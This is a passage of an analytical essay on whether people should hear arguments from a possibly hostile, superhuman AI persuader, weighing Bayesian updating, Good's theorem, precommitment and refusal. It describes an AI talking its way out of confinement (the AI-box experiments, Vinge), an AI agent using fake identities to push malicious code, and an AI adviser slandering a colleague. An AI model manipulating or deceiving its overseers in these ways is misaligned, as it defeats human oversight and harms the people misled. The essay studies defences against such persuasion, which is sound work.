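# Whether to listen to arguments from an AI that may be a hostile and superhuman persuader

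## The question: hearing, believing and acting

Whether to listen to an AI system that may be a hostile and very skilled persuader is a question in AI safety, decision theory and the theory of knowledge. People normally hear an argument before judging it. This is safe if the worst a bad argument can do is fail to convince. It is less obviously safe when the speaker is better at convincing than the hearer is at judging, and nobody knows what the speaker wants.

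Suppose that a regional power company asks an AI system how to prevent blackouts and receives a sixty-page argument for handing its grid switching over to new control software. The argument may be the best thing anyone has written on blackouts, but nobody has established what aims the system has. Its developer trained it to be helpful, though training does not always produce what the developer intended, and somebody else may have tampered with the training data. The company's chief engineer has not yet opened the document. She can read it, delete it, or do one of several things in between.

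The engineer is the *listener*, the person (or group) who must decide whether to hear an argument and what to do about it. The AI system is the *persuader*, which chooses what the listener hears. An *adversarial* persuader picks its arguments to get the listener to do things that harm the listener or others.

*Superhuman persuasion*, in the modest sense, means changing minds or conduct more reliably than the best human persuaders can. There is already evidence for something like this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI systems reliably more persuasive in conversation than human experts, including world championship debaters. In the strong sense, it means the power to convince almost anyone of almost anything, which goes far beyond what those experiments showed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this power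 to that of an intelligent adult who talks a child into acting against the child's own interest. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay about AI advisers in government, takes the intermediate view that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted colleague, but probably could not get them to believe that 1+1=3, and would not need to.

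### Three points at which a policy can bind

The engineer can protect herself at three different points, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

She can control her exposure by not reading the document, which is *refusal*. She can control her belief by reading the document without changing her opinion of the software. Or she can read it and believe whatever she ends up believing, with her conduct limited by a company rule that forbids anyone to hand over the switching on the strength of an AI system's argument. The rule is a *precommitment*, a step taken now that binds what one will believe or do later, whether by resolve or by giving up the power to do otherwise. Somebody who says "it won't persuade me" could be promising that their opinion won't change or that their conduct won't, and these are very different promises.

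The three responses require different abilities. Refusing to read the document takes no strength of mind once the file is gone. Keeping a belief unchanged while reading sixty pages of good argument against it takes a great deal, and people may not be able to do it on purpose. A rule about conduct leaves the engineer free to change her beliefs, but it has to keep binding her after she does, so she must not be able to repeal it on the afternoon she finishes reading. Refusing also means losing whatever was true and useful in the document, whereas under a rule about conduct she knows what it contains and can ask a colleague to test parts of it.

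Avoiding exposure may, for now, be an easy way to stop a persuader. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AIs can out-debate you but cannot make you listen. The essay on government advisers is less reassuring, because a politician who never opens a chatbot still reads staff memos, constituents' emails and think-tank reports, and an AI system may have written or filtered any of them. The engineer can delete one file, but she cannot easily know which of her other papers came from the same source.

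Persuasion can also change more than beliefs. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses the word for directed influence on people's beliefs, preferences, emotional states, attention or identity. A document might leave the engineer's estimate of the software unchanged and still make her angry with her board, or make a blackout seem less serious to her than it did last week. Guarding only her beliefs doesn't protect her from this, but a rule that binds her conduct still holds.

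The UK AI Security Institute reported that in 2026 an AI agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed at the acting stage, when the maintainer spotted the code and refused.

### What an argument should do to a belief

To *update* is to change one's degree of belief in response to evidence or argument. The standard way to calculate the change is to multiply the *prior odds*, the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The result is the *posterior odds*.

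Before she reads anything, the engineer thinks the proposal is sound with probability 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7), meaning that the software does what the document claims and nothing worse. Adopting the proposal gains 10 units if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not, while declining gives 0. Adopting it unread has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so she would decline.

Now suppose she knows for certain that the AI system is honest, and also knows its record. It produces an argument this strong for 80% of sound proposals and, through honest error, for 20% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the odds that the proposal is sound from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 0.63. Adopting is now worth about +2.6, so the argument has changed what she should do.

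If the system is instead hostile, it may want its software on the grid for reasons of its own and be able to write an equally strong document whether or not the proposal is sound. The document is then equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her odds should stay at three to seven, however good the sixty pages are. The argument may still be correct, but its strength is not evidence about the software.

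### What "possibly adversarial" means

The engineer is in neither of those situations, since she does not know which system she has. "Possibly adversarial" is best read as a number: the probability, call it *h*, that the speaker is honest. Her likelihood ratio then mixes the two cases:

$$\frac{0.8h + (1-h)}{0.2h + (1-h)}$$

| Probability that the speaker is honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the proposal is sound, after the argument | Expected gain from adopting |
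|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.63 | +2.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.56 | +1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.39 | −2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | −4 |

With these figures, a strong argument justifies adoption only if she is more than 80% sure that the speaker is honest. If she is 50% sure, the argument should still raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.39, but not far enough to act.

The same arithmetic also applies to her opinion of the speaker. An honest system produces an argument this strong in only 38% of cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), while the hostile one always does. If she initially thought the system equally likely to be honest or hostile, seeing the argument should lower her probability that it is honest to about 0.28. This assumes that hostile systems argue better than honest ones, which may not be true.

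A more important assumption in the table is that the hostile system wants the software installed whether or not it is sound. If a hostile system instead makes a strong case only for proposals that will do damage, then at even chances of honesty the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, and a strong argument for the software should lower the engineer's probability from 0.30 to 0.22.

The natural source for a figure for *h* is a track record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, but in some circumstances it benefits from exploiting that reputation. If a hostile system would have answered the company's last hundred questions just as an honest one would, those hundred good answers are evidence of its competence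 but have a likelihood ratio of 1 on the matter of its honesty.

The essay on government advisers gives an example of the same worry. A busy politician's AI system has long been right, often surprisingly so, and now says that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The essay argues that people look for the wrong signs because they tend to picture a persuader as a salesman. It points out that listeners benefit from believing a useful adviser, and that the false claim comes in the same helpful tone as all the true ones.

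### Honest and right, honest and mistaken, hostile

The 20% in the sum above stands for an honest speaker who is mistaken, a case people tend to forget. The engineer's document could also have come from an honest speaker who is right, or from a hostile one. A mistaken speaker and a hostile one may recommend the same bad software, but what helps against a mistake does not always help against hostility.

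An honest speaker makes its errors by accident. If the engineer asks it for the best objections to its own proposal, it will try to supply them, and if she takes the document to a second expert, there is a fair chance the expert will see what the speaker missed. A hostile speaker picks the error that this engineer and her usual expert are least likely to notice. It can also hold back the best objections, as in the politician's story, where the AI system is asked for the evidence on the other side and supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

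Good reason to trust an AI system's motives is not enough reason to trust its conclusions, because the system may be very persuasive and honestly mistaken. A developer who wants an AI system to be good at moral philosophy might have professional philosophers grade its arguments and then train it towards high grades. This selects for arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be correct, and in philosophy there is often no independent way to check. A system trained like this could talk its listeners into a serious mistake without any ill will.

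Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is sound, but a listener cannot always tell which one she is facing. A hostile speaker can build a misleading case entirely from true statements by leaving out others. Every reason it gave would survive inspection, but she would not see the ones it left out.

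### Ulysses, and an AI behind a text channel

An early version of the problem appears in Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus, in the Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. The Dickinson College Commentaries note that the Sirens promise that whoever listens will sail on knowing more about Troy and everything that happens on earth, and that Circe's advice lets Ulysses experience their power without the penalty. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song and the rope keeps Ulysses from acting on it, so their safety doesn't depend on anyone hearing the song and remaining unpersuaded.

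The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example in the study of rational choice. In *Ulysses unbound*, Elster (2000) argues that, contrary to common sense, having more options and more knowledge is not always better. On Verbeek's (2007) reconstruction, Elster thinks Ulysses needs a rope because a preference is simply what a person would choose if offered the choice. On this view nobody can choose against a preference, so a Ulysses who has come to prefer the meadow will go there. But he can act beforehand to leave himself fewer options when the time comes.

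The story fits the engineer badly in two ways. Circe told Ulysses that the Sirens are deadly, but the engineer has only a probability of danger. Ulysses also loses nothing he needs by sailing past, while a company that ignores a sound proposal goes on having blackouts. Another difficulty in the story does apply to her. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one at the mast. If the engineer reads the document and then sincerely says that the rule against handing over the switching was a mistake, her colleagues have to decide whether she has learned something or lost her judgement, and she will sound much the same in both cases.

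The AI version is more recent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) responded to the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

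In July 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list a short dialogue that set the terms of the later debate. In *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky 2002), one speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that a mind beyond the human level would simply convince them to let it out. The first says that he can "always just say no", and the second answers that the AI "would make you want to let it out". The first speaker is relying on his control over his own actions, but the second thinks the AI will change what he wants, so that he chooses to release it. Yudkowsky had already tested this twice by role-play, playing the AI himself against a *gatekeeper* who alone could release it. His follow-up, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), describes the plan he was attacking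 as holding an AI until it convinced people that it was friendly. That plan makes the AI's own argument the test for its release. Yudkowsky points out in his suggested rules for the role-play that if the AI's player acts the part of an honest AI, the gatekeeper has no way of knowing whether the honesty is real.

### Four positions

Four answers to the engineer's question have serious defenders:

- Listen as one would to anyone else and update as far as the argument and the speaker's record warrant, since, by a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who updates correctly.
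- Refuse to hear the argument, because after hearing it one may no longer be fit to judge it.
- Hear the argument, but settle beforehand what one will do, so that the argument cannot change it.
- Hear only what one can put to a *check*, a test whose result does not depend on trusting the persuader.

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of listener the engineer is. A *calibrated listener* updates by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, allowing for who supplied it. If the AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, she would read the sixty pages, reach a probability of 0.39, and decline the proposal. A *swayed listener* updates by more than the evidence warrants. She might reach 0.63, the probability that would be warranted if the AI were certainly honest, and adopt a proposal worth −2.2 on average, when leaving the file shut would have been worth 0. Can it be rational to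 turn down free evidence? And how persuasive are AIs outside experiments, to people who have been warned?

The third position depends on a psychological question, whether people can hear something and then decide as though they had not. Courts have long experience with this, because they keep some relevant evidence from juries. The position that admits only arguments one can check depends on how many of the important arguments can be checked. The engineer can test software on a simulated grid, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an argument about ethics or about a colleague's loyalty. The company also has to decide how much it is prepared to lose by not reading the document in the inbox, if it really does contain the way to prevent blackouts.

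## The case for listening to every argument

The case for reading the engineer's sixty pages rests on the reader's freedom to reject what they recommend. I. J. Good turned this argument into a theorem in 1967. If somebody can learn something relevant at no cost before making a choice, they can expect to do at least as well by learning it first as by choosing straight away, and better if there is any chance that it will change their choice. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) states the theorem as a rule about money, that somebody with coherent and precise degrees of belief should never pay to avoid free evidence.

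Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces its history. A bettor can work out the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding it, or given that fact and many others about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to gain more. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s but left it unpublished, the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954.

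### An honest tester

The power company's proposal illustrates the gain from listening. The engineer stands to gain or lose 10 by adopting the software. If she relies only on her starting probability of 0.3, she declines and gets 0.

Suppose she now has an honest tester who charges nothing and causes no delay. The tester tries out the software and reports "sound" or "unsound". Whether the software is sound or not, the report is right 80% of the time.

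| Verdict | Software is sound | Software is unsound | Probability of this verdict | Probability that it is sound, after the verdict | Best choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.63 | adopt | +2.6 |
| "Unsound" | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.10 | decline | 0 |

She should adopt if the verdict is "sound" and decline, as she would have done anyway, if it is "unsound". The expected value of listening is therefore 0.38 × 2.63 + 0.62 × 0, or about +1.0.

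That +1.0 is an average. In 14% of cases the tester passes unsound software, the engineer adopts it, and she loses 10 that she would have kept by not asking. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racehorse tip in *Don't Look Now*. The tip might mislead, and the theorem shows only that listening is the better choice given what you know beforehand.

Listening to a less accurate tester is worth less, but its value never falls below zero. If the tester is right 75% of the time, listening is worth +0.5. At 70%, a verdict of "sound" brings the engineer only to even odds, so she gains nothing by acting on it. Between 70% and 30%, she would decline whatever the tester said. Below 30%, the value rises again. A tester who is wrong 80% of the time is worth +1.0 to a listener who knows it, since she can adopt when he says "unsound". Ahmed and Salow's tipster does not have to be reliable either,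 as long as the bettor has some opinion about how reliable he is.

### Why the expected value cannot fall

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Before she hears the verdict, the engineer could write a plan for what she will do in each case. One such plan is to decline regardless of what the tester says, which gives her exactly what she would get without a tester. Her best plan is at least as good as that one, because she could choose that one.

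In symbols, let $P(K)$ be the probability of a state of the world $K$ (here, that the software is sound or that it is unsound), let $U(a,K)$ be the value of an act $a$ in that state, and let $e$ stand for each thing she might learn. If she chooses now, she must pick one act to cover every case, and she expects

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_K P(K)\,U(a,K)$$

Her present probability for each state is the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. In the example, 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 comes back to 0.30. So the same quantity can be split up by what she might have learned, writing $EU(a \mid e)$ for the expected value of act $a$ given $e$:

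$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

If she learns first, she picks the best act separately for each $e$:

$$V_{\text{later}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

The two expressions differ only in where the maximum is taken. If $a^*$ is the act she would choose now, then for every $e$ she might learn, the best act given $e$ is worth at least as much as $a^*$ is given $e$. The same is therefore true of the weighted sums, so $V_{\text{later}}$ is at least as great as $V_{\text{now}}$. They are equal only if $a^*$ is still a best choice whatever she learns.

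Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state separately. Picking separately cannot give a lower total, because each state ends up with at least as much as it would under the single regime.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, brings out several that Good's argument leaves implicit. Taken together with those that others have identified, the main ones are these:

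- The information is free in time, attention and lost opportunities as well as money. Sixty pages are not quite free, but an afternoon's reading is a small cost beside a decision about the grid.
- Finding out does not alter the facts or the options. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure that it is dry, he says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
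- Finding out does not alter what the outcomes are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a plot summary that spoils a crime novel.
- The listener has a definite probability for each possibility. Someone who can only say that the software is "somewhere between unlikely and quite likely" to be sound falls outside the theorem.
- The listener is certain that she will update correctly and will then choose the act that her new probabilities favour. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of what he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst option.

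Critics have built cases in which one or another of these assumptions fails, but the last is the most relevant to a very skilled persuader. It requires the listener to be rational and to be sure in advance that she will still be rational after hearing the argument. Graves (1989) points out that Good's argument was about evidence a person already holds. To decide whether to acquire new evidence, a person has to make a prediction about her later self.

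The theorem can also apply even if the engineer's document, unlike a tester's verdict, contains no fact that she did not already know, only reasoning that connects the facts. Skyrms shows that it holds when the listener cannot list beforehand what she might learn and may just be thinking something through, as long as she regards the reading as a way of learning. This means that if she knew only that she would finish the document giving the proposal a probability of 0.6, she would give it 0.6 now, and likewise for any other probability she might reach. Skyrms's example of someone who lacks this attitude is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous but doesn't think the rocks any safer for that.

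Before she opens the file, the engineer can ask herself whether she would trust the opinion she expects to have after reading it. If she would, Good's theorem implies that she should read the file, but otherwise the theorem doesn't apply.

### When the speaker may be hostile

The result does not depend on the tester's honesty. The AI system described earlier is honest with probability *h* and otherwise writes an equally strong case for any proposal. If the engineer is sure that it is honest, reading its document is worth +1.0, the same as the tester's verdict. At a probability of 0.9 it is worth +0.5, and at 0.8 or below it is worth 0, because she would read the document, raise her estimate a little and decline the proposal. Suspicion can reduce the benefit of listening to zero, but it never produces a loss, provided that her figure for *h* is right.

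Besides writing a strong document, a persuader can decide which tests people run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth is, and a judge who wants to be right. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law obliges him to report the full result. His best design gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Such a result leaves the judge at exactly even odds, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the tests to get convictions.

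Even so, she loses nothing on average. With no investigation she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation she correctly convicts the guilty 30% and correctly acquits another 40%, so she is still right 70% of the time. The prosecutor gets all the benefit, which is the worst he can do to a judge like this.

The innocent defendants among the 60% convicted are worse off. The judge's average result does not change because the model counts a wrongful conviction as no worse than a wrongful acquittal. If she thinks it is worse, her values in the model should reflect that, and she will then require more than even odds of guilt to convict. The theorem protects only the outcomes the listener counts, so an engineer who considers only her company's gains and losses could rationally listen and leave a neighbouring town without power. The judge also has two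 safeguards that the engineer lacks: she can see how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and he cannot hide or distort its findings.

### Mill's argument

On Good's account, an argument that doesn't change the choice has no value. John Stuart Mill thought such an argument was still worth hearing. His *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic defence of hearing every opinion, based on what people lose when they silence one.

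If a silenced opinion is true, the people who silenced it lose the chance to exchange error for truth. They will deny that it is true, but they are fallible, and if they refuse to hear it because they are sure, they are treating their own certainty as absolute certainty. If it is partly true, which Mill thought was the most common case, the accepted opinion is missing something that only its rival can supply. If it is false, people who never have to defend the accepted view against it forget the reasons for their view and eventually lose hold of its meaning. Mill thought that most Christians held the doctrines of Christianity in this way, as dead beliefs.

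Mill says that someone who cannot refute the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion, and that he should hear those reasons from people who believe them, in "their most plausible and persuasive form". By this standard, an AI system that made the best possible case for a view the engineer dislikes would do her a service.

Mill directs his charge of assuming infallibility at authorities. He says he means deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of the answer. An engineer who deletes a file silences nobody, so she is much further from what he condemns than a company that forbade all its staff to read anything an AI system had written.

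Mill also makes a claim about individual judgement that does apply to her. He argues that people whose judgement deserves confidence have earned it by listening to all that others could say against them. He writes that ninety-nine people in a hundred are totally incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident, but that they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience.

Mill's argument depends on conditions that a very able persuader could upset. His wise listener hears people with every kind of opinion, so when one speaker misleads him another can point it out, and wrong opinions gradually give way. The engineer has one document from one speaker. If she hands over control of the grid because of it, the correction may come too late. A defender of Mill can reply that she should hear other speakers before she acts. That is an argument for more listening, but it works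 only if the other speakers can see what the first one has done.

### Discounting for skill

Good's theorem supports the view that people who fear clever speakers should listen to them but give less weight to what they hear, rather than keep away, as they often conclude they should. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a rule for this in a 2019 post on Econlib. When someone sends you an article in favour of a claim, you should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. If it is weaker, you should believe the claim *less* than before. The fact that a brilliant friend believes something is evidence for it, but his arguments should raise your confidence further only if they are even better than you would expect from someone so brilliant, and mediocre ones should lower it.

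Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary advocate can make a strong case for 40% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, while a brilliant advocate can do so for 95% of sound proposals and 80% of unsound ones. The engineer again starts at 0.30.

| Speaker | Her probability after a strong case | Her probability after a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advocate | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Brilliant advocate | 0.34 | 0.10 |

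She should adopt the software after a strong case from the ordinary advocate and decline after an equally strong case from the brilliant one. A weak case from the brilliant advocate is more informative than a strong one, since it lowers her probability from 0.30 to 0.10. Caplan also concludes that silence is evidence. A good advocate who stops arguing may have run out of arguments, so everybody has a reason to keep arguing forever. Caplan suggests avoiding this by building a reputation for speaking only when one has something new to add.

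In the comments under the post, Kevin Jackson noticed that the same article would count against a claim if a genius sent it and in its favour if a fool did. That is odd but not a mistake, because the engineer also learns that the sender found nothing better, and what this tells her depends on the sender's abilities. She doesn't need to discount a calculation in the article that she can redo herself, whoever sent it. Peter Gerdes raised the more damaging objection that people almost never make the best case they can, and that what they post has more to do with their social standing, so a weak argument from a brilliant friend may show only that he was in a hurry.

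Another reader thought that people had already learned to exploit the rule, and quoted Alexander Pope's line about damning with faint praise. This matters more with a hostile speaker. If the speaker knows that the engineer becomes less confident in a claim when an able speaker defends it badly, it can turn her against sound software by deliberately defending the software badly. She can allow for this only if she knows that the speaker might do it.

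### Knowing the right discount

To apply Caplan's rule, the engineer has to know what to expect from a speaker this able, and in particular how often it could make a case this good for unsound software. She has some idea of what to expect from human advocates, because she has bought equipment from salesmen and seen consultants' confident reports turn out wrong. But she has no experience of a speaker far more able than any of them. The formal literature doesn't help much, because it assumes this knowledge. Little (2023) reviews formal models of persuasion and considers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy.

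She needs only a rough estimate of how often the advocate makes a strong case for an unsound proposal. For the brilliant advocate in the table, the true rate is 80%, and she will decide correctly as long as her estimate is above about 41%, so she can be wrong by nearly a factor of two without harm. But if her estimate is below that, and she takes the advocate for something like the honest tester, she will adopt the software after every strong case. Listening is then worth −2.75 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the file unopened.

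If the listener gave no weight to anything a far more capable speaker said, listening would do her no harm, but she would never act on what she heard and would lose whatever an honest system had to offer. To trust such a speaker partly, she has to estimate its skill, and she has to do so partly from how its arguments strike her. If a clumsy persuader flatters her or skips a step, she notices and trusts it less. With a better one she notices nothing wrong and concludes that the case is good, so she is likely to discount too little for the speakers she should discount most.

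## The case for refusing to hear

Instead of working out how much to discount the arguments of a speaker much abler than she is, the engineer could delete the file. Many people already refuse to listen to cold callers and pamphleteers, and do not think themselves irrational for it. Some of the arguments for refusing apply even if the speaker is not hostile.

### Velikovsky and his critics

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading pseudohistory as a young man. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the chronology of the ancient world, seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they were so convincing that he couldn't believe he had ever been taken in. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky.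 He changed his mind this way several more times.

Alexander stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted, and all had seemingly insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. At least three of those four theories had to be false, though all had seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If somebody has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think, he writes, "I just don't want to hear about it."

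The essay's title borrows from psychology, where *learned helplessness* means giving up on escape after repeated failures. Alexander says that giving up is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for a speaker known to be hostile. Alexander bases this on his own inability to tell good arguments from bad ones, so his reasoning applies equally to a sincere crank.

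He trusts his own reason in most cases, and applies the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people should apply it far more widely. He expects that he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and that politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking romantic partners could too. He thinks such a person is right never to let anyone convince them of anything that sounds "weird". He also suspects that clever people are poorly defended, because someone who has never met an argument beyond their own skill has had no reason to develop the defence.

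If an AI system argues better than any human, everybody is in the position Alexander describes for the uneducated person. The rule about weirdness would not help them much, because it works against people who want you to believe something strange. A capable persuader can make a request that sounds ordinary, such as asking a power company to use control software that prevents blackouts.

### From "no evidence" to "don't listen"

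Alexander's premise, that the strength of the document tells the engineer nothing, doesn't by itself justify refusing to read it. She could read all sixty pages, still decline the software and lose only an afternoon. Refusing makes sense if reading might persuade her even though it shouldn't. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky supports this further premise, because the arguments changed his mind several times before he worked out that he should have ignored them.

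Suppose the engineer will adopt the software after any strong argument, as a listener who treats every speaker as honest might. If *h* is the probability that this speaker is honest, reading the argument is worth 5*h* − 4 to her on average. That is 0 when *h* is 0.8 and −1.5 when *h* is 0.5.

So if the engineer is less than 80% sure that the speaker is honest, reading leaves her worse off on average if she is swayed and no better off if she isn't. Even a small chance of being swayed is enough to make reading a bad choice. At *h* = 0.5, a one-in-ten chance makes reading worth −0.15. The result is this stark partly because the example assumes that the force of the argument is the only thing she could learn. A real document might also mention a faulty relay that she could inspect, and she would lose that information by deleting the file.

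Alexander is not consistent about whether he would be swayed. He says that if somebody insists on telling him their theory, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and then totally refuse to change his mind. If he can rely on himself to do that, his only reason to avoid the theory is to save time. Only a listener who doubts that she can hear an argument without changing her mind needs to avoid it.

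A law student commenting under the essay cited *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. While researching the history of eugenics, the student had found that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for sterilisation. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student thought Butler was wrong about everything else and conceded that he may just have been lucky. But Butler had heard the case before he voted, so he is an example of someone who listened and was not persuaded.

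Keeping one's prior is only as good a policy as the prior itself. Alexander takes his from archaeologists, and he admires doctors for something similar. Because many studies are wrong, doctors ignore exciting new results until they have been tested in repeated studies and meta-analyses, and they rely on institutions to sift the evidence. In both cases the listener defers to somebody better qualified who has already judged the question. The engineer can do the same if a competent body has examined the software, but for a new proposal there may be no such body, and the 0.30 she falls back on is her own guess.

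### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), defends refusal for people who are more confident in their beliefs. He thinks you can sometimes know that an argument is misleading without knowing what is wrong with it, and that in such cases you should not engage with it open-mindedly.

Fantl counts you as open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident of your own view after spending significant time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Being willing to keep thinking about it is not enough. Fantl would not call someone open-minded about Zeno's arguments that nothing moves if they spent their life studying them without ever worrying that Zeno might be right.

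His case has three steps:

- You can know that a claim is true even when you face an argument against it that seems compelling throughout and in which you can find no flaw. Most people accept this about a trick proof that 1 = 0. Fantl extends it to some controversial claims in science, history, religion and politics, such as that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy.
- If you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason for doing. Somebody who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
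- The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it lower your confidence.

If you know that Oswald acted alone, you know that any argument to the contrary has a false conclusion, and you should be unwilling to let it change your mind. Fantl adds that listening to such an argument with a closed mind is often insincere or pointless, so in many cases you shouldn't engage with it at all.

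The case depends mostly on its first step, which Fantl supports with the principle that a result you would have expected anyway tells you little. If an argument uses methods you don't understand, you would probably fail to find a flaw even if there were one, so your failure is weak evidence against what you believe.

As an invented example, suppose an expert and an amateur are each 95% confident of a claim when they meet an argument against it. If the claim is false, the argument is sound and seems flawless to either of them 95% of the time. If the claim is true, the argument has a flaw, which the expert misses 5% of the time and the amateur 90% of the time. Neither finds a flaw. The likelihood ratio against the claim is 19 for the expert, whose confidence should drop to 50%, and about 1.06 for the amateur, whose confidence should stay at about 95%.

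So the amateur keeps her belief because she is bad at spotting mistakes. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne doubts that being an amateur can protect knowledge in this way, and Fantl (2024) answers two of his objections in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*.

Ballantyne's amateur might reason that an expert who found no flaw in the argument would have to become less confident, and that she ought to do what an expert would do. Fantl replies that she could just as well say that the argument worries her because she doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. If she learns that an expert has tried and failed, she has new evidence and may lose her knowledge. Fantl seems right. An expert's failure to find a flaw would be strong evidence, but the amateur has only imagined that failure.

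Ballantyne's other objection is harder to answer. Fantl holds that a claim's feeling obvious can sometimes be enough for knowledge. Ballantyne points out that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable because it hasn't been trained on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that you don't have to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople have strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. But most people know about the Earth because they learned it from others who had worked it out, so that example supports trusting experts, as Alexander does with the archaeologists, and gives little support to trusting the feeling of obviousness.

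Fantl admits a larger limit. Under his principle, you should not lower your confidence when you know you are right, but he says very little in his book about when you do know. He compares the principle to the rule that it is safe to shoot a gun if it is empty. The rule is true, but someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill a person by trying to follow it.

Fantl's argument covers only what the engineer already knows. She doesn't know whether the software is sound and gives it a probability of 0.3, so the argument gives her no grounds for deleting the document. It could still justify her in disregarding particular passages that conflict with things she does know. If page forty argues that the company never needs anybody who can switch the grid by hand, and she remembers the storm in which hand switching kept the hospital supplied, she can disregard page forty without refuting it.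 Fantl insists that "you haven't answered my argument" is not by itself a sufficient complaint against someone. The persuader also has to show that she doesn't know what she claims to know. This may help people who debate with a tireless AI system, since it will usually produce more arguments than they can answer.

### The dogmatism paradox

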